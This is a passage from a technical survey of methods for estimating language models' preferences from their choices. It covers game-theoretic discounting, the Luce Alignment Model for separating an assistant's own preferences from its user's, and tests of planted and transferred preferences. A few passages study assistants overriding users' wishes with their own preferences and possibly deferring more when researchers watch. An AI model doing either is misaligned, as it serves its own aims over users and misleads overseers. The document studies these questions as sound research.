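In the two-round game, the log odds of giving 10 tokens rather than none in round 1 might be 1.6. With a λ of 5, a selfish chooser with γ = 0.8 would produce this, since 5 × (−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 1.6. The same figure could also come from a chooser who ignores the future but gets enough satisfaction from contributing to outweigh the cost.

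An exclusion restriction can separate these explanations. The researcher needs something that changes the future consequences of an action without changing how much the chooser values it now, and the partner's rule could do this. If the partner contributes a fixed amount whatever happens, giving has the same immediate effects but brings no later reward. The selfish chooser's log odds then fall from 1.6 to −2.0, while those of the chooser who enjoys contributing stay at 1.6. The drop of 3.6 equals λ × 0.9γ, which gives γ = 0.8 once λ is known.

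Larger future rewards would also help to separate discounting from one-step planning. If γ is positive, a chooser who discounts will pursue a large enough reward. A chooser who ignores the future 30% of the time will miss the reward about 30% of the time, however large it is. Lapses similarly limit how often a chooser takes the better option, but they also occur in one-round games, where one-step planning has no effect.

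The PBM's games therefore contain suitable variation, because they include both fixed and reactive partners and differ in their number of rounds. Abels and colleagues do not present these features as exclusion restrictions, and there are reasons to doubt that they affect only the future. For example, a language model might prefer to reward a partner who copies its generosity, and the partner's rule would then change the immediate value of giving.

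The number of rounds may also affect a model's choices even if the model does not plan ahead. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested the Qwen 2.5 family in a repeated public goods game. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they did not contribute less in the final round, even when the prompt identified it. Planning could explain the extra cooperation in open-ended games, but a selfish planner would also have stopped contributing in the final round. Generosity could explain why contributions stayed steady. Teo suggests that the models associate open-ended games with cooperation. If so, a researcher who assumed that the number of rounds affects choices only through planning would overestimate γ.

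These models are older, and not all models show this pattern. Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models stopped cooperating in the last round of a finite game.

A chooser may also be present-biased, giving the current round extra weight relative to all later ones. Economists represent this with a second factor, β, so that rewards one, two and three rounds away have weights of βγ, βγ² and βγ³.

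| | One round later | Two rounds later | Three rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8, γ = 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| β = 0.9, γ = 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Abbring and colleagues show that two exclusion restrictions usually narrow β and γ to a finite number of possible pairs. In practice, they can estimate the product βγ precisely, but not β and γ separately. They recommend looking for preference reversals instead. For example, someone might prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but wait the extra day if both dates were a year away. Researchers can easily give a language model both choices. The PBM has no β, so present bias would probably show up partly as one-step planning.

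### Beliefs about other players

A language model's choices in games also depend on what it expects others to do. In a one-round public goods game, giving a token costs 0.4 whatever the partner does, so a selfish player's choice does not depend on expectations, but in the collective-risk dilemma it does. Suppose the threshold is 10 tokens and players who miss it have a 70% chance of losing everything they kept. A selfish player then gains by covering a shortfall only if it is smaller than 7 tokens, so one who expects the partner to give 5 should give 5, and one who expects 0 or 10 should give nothing.

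Abels and colleagues avoid most of this problem by telling the language model its partner's rule and assuming the model believes it. If the partner's rule were unknown, a researcher could first estimate the model's preferences in the public goods game, then use them to infer its expectations in the collective-risk dilemma. This would work only if the preferences were the same in both games, but Abels and colleagues found that some estimated weights differed between the two.

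Researchers often describe a player's expectations about other players by the player's depth of reasoning. A level-0 player follows a fixed rule, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, and so on. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that an action can reveal a player's level only if each level leads to a different action.

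Many games fail this condition. In a simple negotiation, two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims three of ten identical items, a level-1 player claims the remaining seven. A level-2 player expects the other player to claim seven and so claims three, the same as the level-0 player.

Zhang and Sarkar designed games that meet the condition. In one, five players sit in a ring, and each names a number from 1 to 20 and receives that amount. A player earns a bonus of 10 for naming exactly 3 less than the left neighbour and 3 for naming exactly 7 more than the right neighbour. If level 0 names 20, the best responses at levels 1 to 9 are 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Level 10 returns to 20, so the game can distinguish levels only up to 9. Because the sequence is irregular, a language model can't find the answer by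 repeatedly subtracting the same number.

They tested four models on this game and three others. When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, the models usually reached the right depth. Most errors came from taking the wrong number of reasoning steps, while the best response at each step was usually correct. When the models had to infer an opponent's depth from 30 past moves, accuracy fell sharply in some games. A language model can therefore respond correctly to a mistaken belief, an error that the lapse rate and precision would misdescribe.

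These tests identify beliefs by assuming that players care only about their own payoffs. A language model that also preferred its neighbours to earn their bonuses might choose a different number at the same depth of reasoning, so a researcher would need to know its preferences before inferring its beliefs from its choice.

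## Separating the model's preferences from those of the person it serves

A model that books travel or manages savings for someone may draw on two sets of preferences, its own and the user's. The methods described so far estimate one preference at a time, so they cannot show whose it is. If a model and its user both like trains, the model will book the train whether it is following the user's preference or its own. The difference matters when the user's tastes change or the model gets a new user.

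### Alignment and compliance

*A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment* (Suleymanov, 2026) distinguishes an assistant's alignment from its compliance. Alignment is how similar its preferences are to the user's, and compliance is how much it defers to the user, regardless of its own preferences.

Suleymanov's Luce Alignment Model starts from the Luce rule, under which a chooser picks each option with a probability proportional to a positive number, here called its strength. This is the logit in another form, with a strength of exp(λV), so it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Let u be the strengths that describe the user and v those that describe the assistant's own preference. With probability α the assistant chooses as the user would, and otherwise it follows its own preference. From a list of options S, it picks option x with probability

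P(x|S) = α·u(x)/u(S) + (1 − α)·v(x)/v(S)

where u(S) and v(S) are the sums of the strengths on the list.

For example, an assistant might choose between a train, a coach and a flight. The user's strengths are u = (4, 2, 1), the assistant's own are v = (1, 2, 4), and α is 0.7. The table lists the percentages in the same order as the options.

| Options offered | User's choices | Assistant's own preference | Assistant's actual choices |
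|---|---|---|---|
| Train, coach, flight | 57, 29, 14 | 14, 29, 57 | 44, 29, 27 |
| Train, coach | 67, 33 | 33, 67 | 57, 43 |
| Coach, flight | 67, 33 | 33, 67 | 57, 43 |
| Train, flight | 80, 20 | 20, 80 | 62, 38 |

### Why a longer list reveals a second preference

When the assistant can book only the train or the coach, its odds of choosing the train over the coach are about 1.31 to 1. Adding a flight raises those odds to 1.55 to 1. The odds implied by the user's preferences stay at 2 to 1, and those implied by the assistant's own preferences stay at 1 to 2, so neither set of preferences violates IIA by itself.

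Adding the flight changes the odds between the train and the coach because the assistant picks the flight in 57% of the choices it makes for itself but only 14% of those it makes for the user. The share of train and coach bookings made on the user's behalf therefore rises from 70% to 82%, which moves the odds closer to those implied by the user's preferences.

Suleymanov proves that an assistant of this kind satisfies IIA only if α is 0 or 1, or if v is proportional to u. Any violation therefore means that the assistant mixes two different sets of strengths. However, such a mixture doesn't violate IIA for every pair of options. In this example, the odds of the train against the flight are 1.63 on both lists because the two preferences mirror each other.

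### Recovering α from the user's choices

If researchers can observe the user's choices as well as the assistant's, they can recover the whole model. The user's odds give u directly, up to a common scale. To find α, take two lists S and T that both contain x and y, and write P for the assistant's choice probabilities and H for the user's. Then calculate

Δ = P(x|S)P(y|T) − P(y|S)P(x|T)

Φ = P(x|S)H(y|T) + H(x|S)P(y|T) − P(y|S)H(x|T) − H(y|S)P(x|T)

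Δ is zero if the assistant's odds of x against y are the same on both lists. Φ is the same comparison with one list's odds taken from the assistant and the other's from the user. Substituting the mixture into both gives Δ = α(1 − α)M and Φ = (1 − α)M, where M depends only on u, v and the lists, so Δ/Φ = α.

With the full list as S and the train and coach as T, Δ is 0.030 and Φ is 0.043, which gives α = 0.7. Subtracting the user's part from the assistant's choices then gives v. The assistant takes the train from the full list 44.3% of the time, and the user's part accounts for 0.7 × 57.1%, or 40 points. Dividing the remaining 4.3 points by 0.3 gives the 14% in the table.

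The calculation needs a lot of data because Δ and Φ are small differences between products. With 100 answers to each of these two lists and the user's probabilities known exactly, the standard error of α is roughly 0.34. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 1,100 answers per list. A language model can supply that many, but a person cannot. In Ellis and Huang's *Should I State or Should I Show?*, each participant made only 13 choices before an agent took over.

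If the assistant's choices match the user's exactly, Δ and Φ are both zero and the formula fails. The assistant may then be either fully compliant or fully aligned. A second user with different tastes would distinguish these cases, provided the assistant's own preference stays the same. A compliant assistant would switch to the new user's choices, while one that followed only its own preference would keep choosing what the first user liked.

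### When only the assistant's choices are visible

A company that runs a booking assistant may have records of millions of its choices but none of what users would have chosen themselves. Someone who sees only the last column of the example's table cannot tell who prefers the train. Swapping the two preferences, so that u = (1, 2, 4) and v = (4, 2, 1), and changing α to 0.3 leaves that column unchanged. The assistant could be mostly deferring to a user who likes trains, or mostly overriding one who likes flying.

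Suleymanov proves that when there are at least four options and the choices violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), the only remaining ambiguity is which preference belongs to the user and which to the model. Researchers can then learn what the two preferences are and that, for example, one has a weight of 0.7 and the other 0.3. The result holds for all but exceptional parameter values.

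The proof starts with a guess, κ, for the ratio of the user's strength for y to that for x. For each list S that contains both options, the researcher calculates P(x|S)κ − P(y|S). If κ is correct, the user's part cancels and the remainder is inversely proportional to v(S), the assistant's total strength for the options in S. The reciprocals of these remainders must then add up as the strengths do, so the reciprocal for all four options plus the reciprocal for x and y alone equals the sum of the reciprocals for the two three-option lists that contain x and y. This condition gives a cubic equation in κ, whose roots include the user's ratio, the assistant's ratio and usually a false one.

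In Suleymanov's example, the true α is 0.75 and the roots for one option are 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. Pairing 2 with 0.8 implies that α is 0.75 or 0.25, while pairing 2 with 1.34 implies 0.41 or 0.59. The remaining pair would put α outside the range from 0 to 1. Repeating the calculation for another option gives 0.75, 0.25, 0.06 or 0.94, so only 0.75 and 0.25 fit both options.

With three options, the choices give five independent rates and the model has five unknowns, so no rates are left over to test the model. Four options give 17 rates for seven unknowns. If α is known, three options are nearly always enough to recover the two sets of strengths, according to *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020).

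One outside fact can resolve the label swap. If the researcher knows that the user prefers the train to the flight, u must be (4, 2, 1). Such facts would also help with Suleymanov's proposal to compare an assistant's compliance in the laboratory with its compliance in ordinary use. A lower α in ordinary use could mean that the assistant defers to users mainly when researchers are watching. But an estimate of "0.7 or 0.3" is of little use until the researcher knows which number is the user's weight.

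### Mistakes that look like a second preference

IIA violations imply a second preference only if nothing else causes them, but lapses also cause them. For example, an assistant that follows the user 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random fits the model exactly, with α = 0.7 and equal strengths for every option in v. These estimates would mean that the assistant is indifferent among the options and partly disobedient, although it may simply be unreliable.

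A difference in precision has a similar effect. Strengths depend on both the ranking and how closely choices follow it, so doubling λ squares every strength. An assistant with the same preference as the user but twice the precision has v = (16, 4, 1). At α = 0.7, its odds of choosing the train over the coach rise from 2.41 to 2.44 when the flight is added to the list. The violation is small, but with enough data, fitting the model would yield two different preferences for choosers who value everything identically. The scale problem therefore affects any measure of alignment that compares u with v directly.

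Estimates of the user's preferences can also be wrong. Researchers may pool many people to get enough data, and a group with different tastes violates IIA, just as a model does when its chains of thought focus on different considerations. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) gives an example in which half the population prefers dogs as pets and half prefers cats, so adding "feline" to a list of "dog" and "cat" should take choices only from "cat".

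A poor description of the user's wishes may be the most common cause. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, agents predicted 65% of a person's later choices between lotteries with no information about that person, 71% with the person's written instructions and 74% with the person's earlier choices. With instructions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from those earlier choices, they predicted 73%. Ellis and Huang therefore attribute most of the gap between instructions and choices to how hard people find it to put their preferences into words. If an assistant follows instructions where they apply and otherwise guesses what most people would prefer, its choices would look like a mixture, and α would partly measure how complete the instructions were.

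In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model another possibility, that the AI misreads the list of options before it recommends one. Their model has no randomness, and more than one preference generally fits the same recommendations. They leave a version with choice probabilities for later work.

### Testing the model's assumptions

Compliance may also vary with the situation. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) compared models told to mirror people's expressed views with models told to consider their long-term interests. On policy issues where experts don't agree, the models told to consider long-term interests showed more bias, which often reflected their default positions.

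Even a modest change in α can badly distort the estimate. If the travel assistant's α is 0.7 with two options but 0.8 with three, the formula gives 0.85 for the train and coach, which is higher than either true value, and 0.4 for the coach and flight. Every pair would give the same answer if α were fixed, so comparing pairs is a way to check that assumption. Suleymanov proves that the model fits the choices of both user and assistant if and only if five conditions hold, one of which is this agreement between pairs.

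| Condition | What it requires | A possible reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Positivity | Both choosers sometimes pick every option | Greedy decoding |
| IIA for the user | The user's odds do not depend on the rest of the list | The data pool people with different tastes |
| Proportionality | Every pair and every two lists imply the same α | Compliance changes with the list |
| Bounded instability | The implied α lies strictly between 0 and 1 when the assistant violates IIA | The list itself changes how the assistant chooses |
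| Bounded divergence | The assistant picks each option more than α times as often as the user does | The assistant refuses something the user wants |

An assistant might copy the user perfectly with two options but overlook the middle option in a list of three. Then Δ equals Φ, so the formula gives α = 1. But a fully compliant assistant would match the user on the longer list too, so bounded instability fails and reveals the mistake. Lapses and differences in precision, however, pass all five conditions, because both produce mixtures of Luce rules.

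### A context effect without a user

These problems can arise even when a system isn't serving anyone's preferences. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list. One task was to match customers' messages to banking topics, with one correct label per message. For each message, they offered Jev the correct label and the most popular wrong one, then added a paraphrase of the wrong label.

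| Label | Two labels | With the paraphrase | Mixture with α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65.6% | 64.0% | 65% |
| Wrong | 34.4% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | – | 12.4% | 12% |

A single Luce rule in which the paraphrase was as strong as the original would have cut the correct label's share to about 49%. The mixture in the last column fits much better. It combines, in a ratio of about 1.9 to 1, a preference that almost always takes the correct label and one that takes the wrong label or its paraphrase. A simpler explanation than two preferences is that Jev treats the paraphrase as a partial substitute for the original. But someone who thought that Jev was working for a user could conclude from the mixture that it follows the user 65% of the time and otherwise pursues a goal of its own. The figures average over 547 questions, but the odds also shifted within individual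 questions.

Another test by Rajput and colleagues reveals the mistake. They added labels from unrelated subjects, such as a news topic in a banking question. These labels received at most 0.1% of the probability. In a mixture of Luce rules, a new option can only take probability from the others, so neither original label could lose more than 0.1 percentage points. Even with original shares of 90% and 10%, this would change the log odds by only about 0.01. On questions where the wrong label had at least 10%, the typical shift was above 0.2, which is too large for any mixture of fixed Luce preferences to explain.

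If adding an option raised an existing option's share, that would rule out a mixture for the same reason. Researchers could look for such a rise in hiring choices, where *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favoured a candidate more when the list included someone clearly worse than that candidate.

Asking Jev a separate yes-no question about each label made its scores almost independent of the list but lowered its accuracy by 8.7 percentage points. Asking separate questions would not help to estimate compliance, because it would remove the IIA violations that the Luce Alignment Model uses to recover α.

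A language model may also assume a user when the prompt doesn't describe one. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) suggests that models infer a user's beliefs and preferences from the context, which could explain why the frontier models it tested were the most sensitive to context. An apparent second preference might then reflect the model's inference about the user.

### Evidence from real assistants

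No published study appears to have fitted the Luce Alignment Model to a real AI system's choices. Suleymanov illustrates it with invented probabilities. Ellis and Huang cite it but instead measure how well agents predict people. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues fit a single cost function, rather than a mixture of two preferences, to a model's decisions.

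Economists who study delegation have mostly looked at its results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for buying and selling agents, which then negotiated with one another. Outcomes varied at least as much as in negotiations between people, and they depended on who had written the instructions, even though the agents had no information about the writers' characteristics. Users therefore still influence outcomes when they delegate, but differences in outcomes alone do not show whether an agent also has preferences of its own. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) comes closer to estimating compliance. It found that Llama 3.3 70B agents put less weight on a partner's risk preferences than people did, although the partner was another agent rather than a user.

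A more direct approach is to test the assistant on choices where the user's wishes favor neither option. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to pick completely at random between two leisure activities for a user. Across 100 activities, how often GPT-5.5 picked each one correlated at 0.82 with the preferences it had stated in separate conversations. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model could use a coin-flipping tool.

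The model may have been choosing what it thought was best for the user. Betley and colleagues found that its stated preferences usually predicted its picks better than its ratings of the user's welfare did, but the two measures were too closely correlated to rule out this explanation. The picks also do not identify α. If the model picks one activity 65% of the time, it could be obeying the request in 70% of cases and always taking its favourite in the rest, or ignoring the request and preferring that activity only weakly.

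*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) used a similar design for online searches. Agents built on 12 models favoured items from certain sources even when other items met the same requirements. Supplying missing information reduced the effect, so part of it probably came from beliefs about quality.

To fit the full model, researchers would need to vary both the list of options and the user. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave shopping agents user profiles, such as a tight budget or a willingness to pay more for quality. A researcher could offer each profile's agent the same lists of four or more products and estimate the strengths of both the user's preferences and the model's own. The user's should change with the profile, while the model's should stay the same. If both change, the strengths attributed to the model are not fixed preferences, and may instead reflect its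 inferences about what the profile leaves out.

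## Checking the estimate against known preferences and new tasks

A utility function can fit a model's choices closely and still misrepresent what the model prefers. Researchers can check in two main ways. They can give a model a known preference and see whether their method recovers it, or estimate a preference in one task and use it to predict choices in another.

### Training a model to have a known preference

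Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to have different risk weights. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes its parameters. The target risk weight b was 0.0001 for one copy, a value that implies near indifference to risk, and 0.0045 for the other. For each training pair of portfolios, the target utility function implies log odds of λ(Δμ − bΔR), and training moved the model's logits towards that value. Training also penalized the model for favoring a label, for answering with anything other than a listed label, and for changing its odds when an inferior third portfolio appeared.

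Buchanan and Foster then estimated both preferences from pairs that they had not used in training.

| | Untuned Llama | Target b = 0.0001 | Target b = 0.0045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated b | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.004560 |
| Standard error of b | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.000017 |
| Estimated λ | 0.039 | 1.001 | 0.719 |
| R² | 0.886 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| IIA | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |

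Both estimates are close to their targets. Buchanan and Foster write that the targets fall within the 95% confidence intervals, but their standard errors imply intervals of 0.000081 to 0.000093 and 0.004527 to 0.004593, and neither contains its target. The differences matter little in practice. In the earlier choice between a 6% return with a 20% standard deviation and a 14% return with a 40% standard deviation, the second copy should take the riskier portfolio 79.4% of the time if b is the target of 0.0045 and 78.5% if b is the estimate of 0.00456.

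### What this shows about a preference nobody planted

This was an easy test, because Buchanan and Foster used the same utility function to train the copies and to estimate their preferences. The test would have caught a reversed sign or a badly chosen set of portfolio pairs. It could not have shown that the utility function is wrong for an ordinary model, because these two copies were trained to follow it. The new pairs also fell within the range of returns and risks covered in training.

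The tuned copies are also much easier to measure than the original. Their precision is 18 to 26 times higher, and the utility function explains almost all the variation in their logits. A method that works on them may still work poorly on the untuned Llama, whose estimated risk weight depends heavily on the wording of the question. Buchanan and Foster's comparison of wordings covers only the seven untuned models, so it does not show whether a planted preference would persist if the wording changed.

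A chooser can be inconsistent even when the estimate of b is accurate. With an earlier training objective that concentrated on matching the target log odds, the copy with the lower target also had an estimated b of 0.0001, with an R² of 0.9997. But it scored only 0.606 on reflexivity and 0.355 on IIA, so its answers depended on labels and on irrelevant options.

Recovering a planted preference supports the estimate for an ordinary model only if that model's logits depend on return and risk in a similar way, which the recovery alone cannot show. A kitchen scale that weighs a 100-gram brass weight correctly will probably weigh flour correctly too, because both press on it in the same way.

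Researchers could make the test harder by planting behavior that violates the estimator's assumptions. One model could have the misreading from the earlier example, treating every standard deviation as 20% too large and so looking more cautious than it is. A second model could choose by a rule unrelated to risk, such as preferring even-numbered returns. The regression would still produce a risk weight, and researchers could check whether the standard error and the fit were enough to tell them not to trust it.

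### Planting a preference with instructions

Researchers can plant preferences with a prompt, which, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't require access to a model's parameters. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 personas, 23 of which had target weights and so serve as planted preferences. Some put all their weight on money, equality or the environment, while others divided it equally between two or three of these. Personas that gave weight to money also differed in s, the partner's share of that concern, which was 0, 0.5 or 1.

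The estimates broadly followed the targets. Pooled over all the weights, the correlation between target and estimate was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool resource dilemma and 0.83 in a separate set of questionnaire-style choices. The estimates reflected extreme instructions most clearly. For personas with inequality weights of −1 and 1, the average estimates from the games were −0.988 and 0.982.

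Intermediate weights were much harder to tell apart. Personas with an intended weight on money of 1/3 had an average estimate of 0.471 in the games, and those with an intended weight of 1/2 had an average of 0.484, so a difference of 0.167 in the instructions shrank to 0.013 in the estimates. These averages combine personas that also differ in other weights, so they do not establish that the method confuses any particular pair of personas. But they do show that a high correlation does not guarantee that the method can distinguish intermediate weights. If the targets were 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 1 and the estimates were 0, 0.48, 0.48 and 1, the correlation would be 0.98 even though the middle two estimates were identical.

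An estimate could miss its target because of the instructions or the estimator, and a parameter recovery test could help distinguish the two. Researchers would simulate choosers with money weights of exactly 1/3 and 1/2 in the same games, then estimate those weights. If the estimates were again nearly equal, the problem would lie in the games or the estimator. If they differed clearly, the problem would lie in the instructions or in how the language models followed them.

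The choice of game affects the estimates. A persona told to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-risk dilemma and 0.879 in the public goods game, but only 0.423 in the common-pool resource dilemma. This may be because a player in the last game who limits its use of the shared stock often earns more while also protecting the stock. The same action can then serve either motive, which makes the weights on earnings and the environment hard to separate.

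### From questionnaires to games

Abels and colleagues used questionnaire-style choices to check whether a preference measured in one kind of task predicts behaviour in another. The choices came from 15 instruments, ten of them established tests from economics and psychology. In some, the model divided tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it chose between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental charity or using them to retire carbon emission permits. They fitted the same utility function to these choices as to the games. Because each choice stood alone, they included only precision and lapses as sources of error.

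Without a persona, all three language models looked much more generous in the questionnaires than in the games. The estimate of s was about 0.5 in the questionnaires, so a token for the recipient counted about as much as a token for the model. In every game, the estimate was close to zero. The environmental weight was also high in the questionnaires and lower in the games.

The difference in s is large enough to change the predicted behavior. In the earlier public goods game, each contributed token costs the giver 0.4 and brings the partner 0.9. If only money matters, a player in the last round should contribute everything if s is above about 0.31 and nothing if it is below. Someone who relied on the questionnaires would therefore expect full contributions from a model that is selfish according to the game estimates.

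To rule out poor planning as an explanation, Abels and colleagues used the questionnaire estimates to predict choices only in final rounds, where there is no later round to plan for. In all three games, the models still earned more for themselves than predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money although the questionnaires implied a more even division.

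The gap in environmental weights is harder to interpret than the gap in s. The questionnaires offered donations to a real kind of cause, whereas the games reported environmental units that came from contributions or changes in a stock. A model could care about carbon permits but not abstract units without being inconsistent. Tokens for another party are more comparable across the two settings, although a passive recipient differs from a partner who also makes decisions.

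### From one game to another

Estimates carried over better between games. Abels and colleagues took all the parameters fitted in one game, including those for mistakes, and used them to predict choices in another without refitting. They compared these predictions with those of a planner that knew the persona's intended weights and almost always took the best action. The transferred estimates predicted choices correctly more often than the planner in most comparisons. The exceptions were transfers to the common-pool resource dilemma for Qwen and from that game to the public goods game for Muse.

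They also assigned higher probability to the observed choices in every case, but the comparison was with a planner with almost no noise, which is as weak a baseline here as it was within a single game. Predictions of average outcomes, such as each player's earnings, improved in every transfer from the collective-risk dilemma but got worse in every transfer from the common-pool resource dilemma to the public goods game.

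These results come from models with personas, whose choices are easier to predict. A model told to be selfish will probably be selfish in both games, and a method that learns this from the first game will do well in the second. The transfer also included the parameters for mistakes, so its success cannot be attributed to the preferences alone. If a model tended to repeat its last action in both games, knowing this would improve the predictions even if the estimated preferences were wrong. Researchers could measure each contribution separately by transferring only the preferences and refitting the mistake parameters, then doing the reverse.

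### Preferences that do not change effort

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, or adopting different policies. They then fitted utilities to these choices using the method from *Utility Engineering*, and the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of held-out choices.

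Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models compared the texts without seeing the promised outcome.

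| Comparison | First text judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Urged to make an effort or not | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Promising the preferred outcome made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' writing, even though the other rows show that the models could vary that quality and that the judges could notice. The result was similar when the outcomes differed more in utility and when the models could reason before writing essays. The models also wrote no better for an outcome they ranked highly than when the prompt promised nothing, which suggests that they were not simply doing their best for both outcomes in a pair because both were good.

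This is strong evidence that fitted utilities do not predict effort in such tasks, but weaker evidence that the models have no preferences. A model trained to follow instructions may write to the standard the user requests and ignore prizes, while still ranking outcomes consistently when asked to choose. The models may also not have treated the sponsor as real. The drop in quality for harmful outcomes shows that the promised consequence can affect quality, although the drop could be a trained reaction to harmful text.

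Zhou and Ackerman also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore transfer to other situations where a model picks or recommends something, without affecting how well it performs a task.

### Stated and revealed rankings

Researchers often compare a model's stated preferences, taken from its answers to abstract questions, with its revealed preferences, inferred from its choices in specific situations. *Mind the Gap* shows how much this comparison depends on which answers models are allowed to give. The study covered 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. For the stated ranking, the models picked which of two values should take priority. For the revealed ranking, they chose between two actions in each of 3,000 dilemmas, and each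 choice counted as a win for the values that supported the chosen action.

When models could answer that two values were equal or that the answer depended on the situation, they gave one of these neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the questions about stated preferences. The researchers left neutral answers out of the rankings and measured how closely the stated and revealed rankings agreed.

| Stated questions | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
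|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher; for Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The protocol also affects whether more capable models look more consistent. Among the 16 models with a capability score, capability and agreement correlated at −0.20 when every question forced a choice, 0.58 when only the stated questions allowed neutral answers, and −0.04 when both kinds of question allowed them.

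Neutral answers probably helped at first because they removed close comparisons, in which a forced answer may depend on position or wording. But they leave less data. The stated questions covered 240 ordered pairs of values in five wordings, or 1,200 answers. If 95% are neutral, only 60 remain, and each value appears in seven or eight of them. A ranking based on so few answers can easily disagree with another by chance. The near-zero correlations in the last row therefore do not show that the models' choices contradict their stated values.

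Measurement error limits the correlation between stated and revealed rankings, even with plenty of data. Suppose a stated ranking correlates at 0.6 with a second one made from different wordings, and a revealed ranking correlates at 0.5 with a second one made from different dilemmas. Even if the stated and revealed rankings reflect the same preference, we should expect them to correlate at only about √(0.6 × 0.5), or 0.55. *Mind the Gap* used near-deterministic answers and describes its rankings as stable across identical runs, but that stability does not measure how they would change with new wordings or dilemmas.

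In what amounts to a test with a planted preference, the researchers also put each model's stated ranking of values into its system prompt and told it to choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. If the models had followed this rule and the dilemmas measured values well, the stated and revealed rankings should have moved closer together. For many models, including all those in the Claude family, they moved further apart. The models may not have followed the instruction, or they may have identified different values in the dilemmas than the dataset's labels did. If the labels are the problem, some of the original gap between stated and revealed preferences comes from the dilemmas rather than the models.

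Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that a model's answers to surveys of cultural values shift with the format of the questions, so a gap between two surveys may reflect only their formats. A study that compares stated and revealed preferences should therefore vary the format within each type of question before interpreting a difference between the two kinds of preference.

### Stated beliefs and actual decisions

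A prediction can also fail because the researcher is wrong about the model's beliefs. If a model reports a 20% chance that a patient is ill and still recommends treatment, it seems to consider a missed illness at least four times as bad as needless treatment. But if it is acting on a probability of 50%, the recommendation implies only that it considers a missed illness at least as bad as needless treatment. A utility function estimated from the reported probability would then fail in a task where the probabilities are known.

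Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) developed a test of reported beliefs in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that does not assume a particular utility function. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the reported probability contains all the model's information about the condition, the decision should add no information about whether the patient has it. For instance, among patients given a 30% chance, those the model diagnoses should have the condition no more often than the rest. The model should also move from ruling the condition out towards diagnosing it as the reported probability rises.

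The test covered four model versions on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations, the decision contained information that the reported probability did not. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by only about 5 to 6% on average, compared with 15% for Llama 4 Scout. The second condition was clearly violated only once. The stronger models' reported probabilities are thus a reasonable but incomplete guide to the beliefs behind their decisions.

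Like Rambachan's test of judges, this one relies on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a patient's characteristics matter only because they help predict the illness. Passing the test would not prove that the reported beliefs are real, since a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport them and still pass.

### Why a preference might not transfer

When a preference estimated in one task fails to predict choices in another, and wrong beliefs don't explain the failure, three main explanations remain. The model may have no stable preference. It may have a preference that depends on the context, such as being generous to a passive recipient but not to a partner that can look after itself. Or it may have the same preference in both tasks but make a kind of mistake that the researcher's error model leaves out.

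The third explanation can easily be mistaken for the second. Suppose a language model plays a one-round game in which it can give either 0 or 10 tokens. Without bad habits, it would give 10 tokens 90% of the time, but in half of all games it answers 0 regardless of the consequences, so it gives 10 only 45% of the time overall. Under an error model with uniform lapses, a chooser that prefers to give would still do so at least 50% of the time, so the researcher would conclude that the language model prefers not to give.

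Asking how many tokens the model wants to keep would reveal the habit. An answer of 0 would then mean giving everything away, and the model would give 10 tokens 95% of the time. A model that instead preferred not to give in this game would give 45% of the time under either wording.

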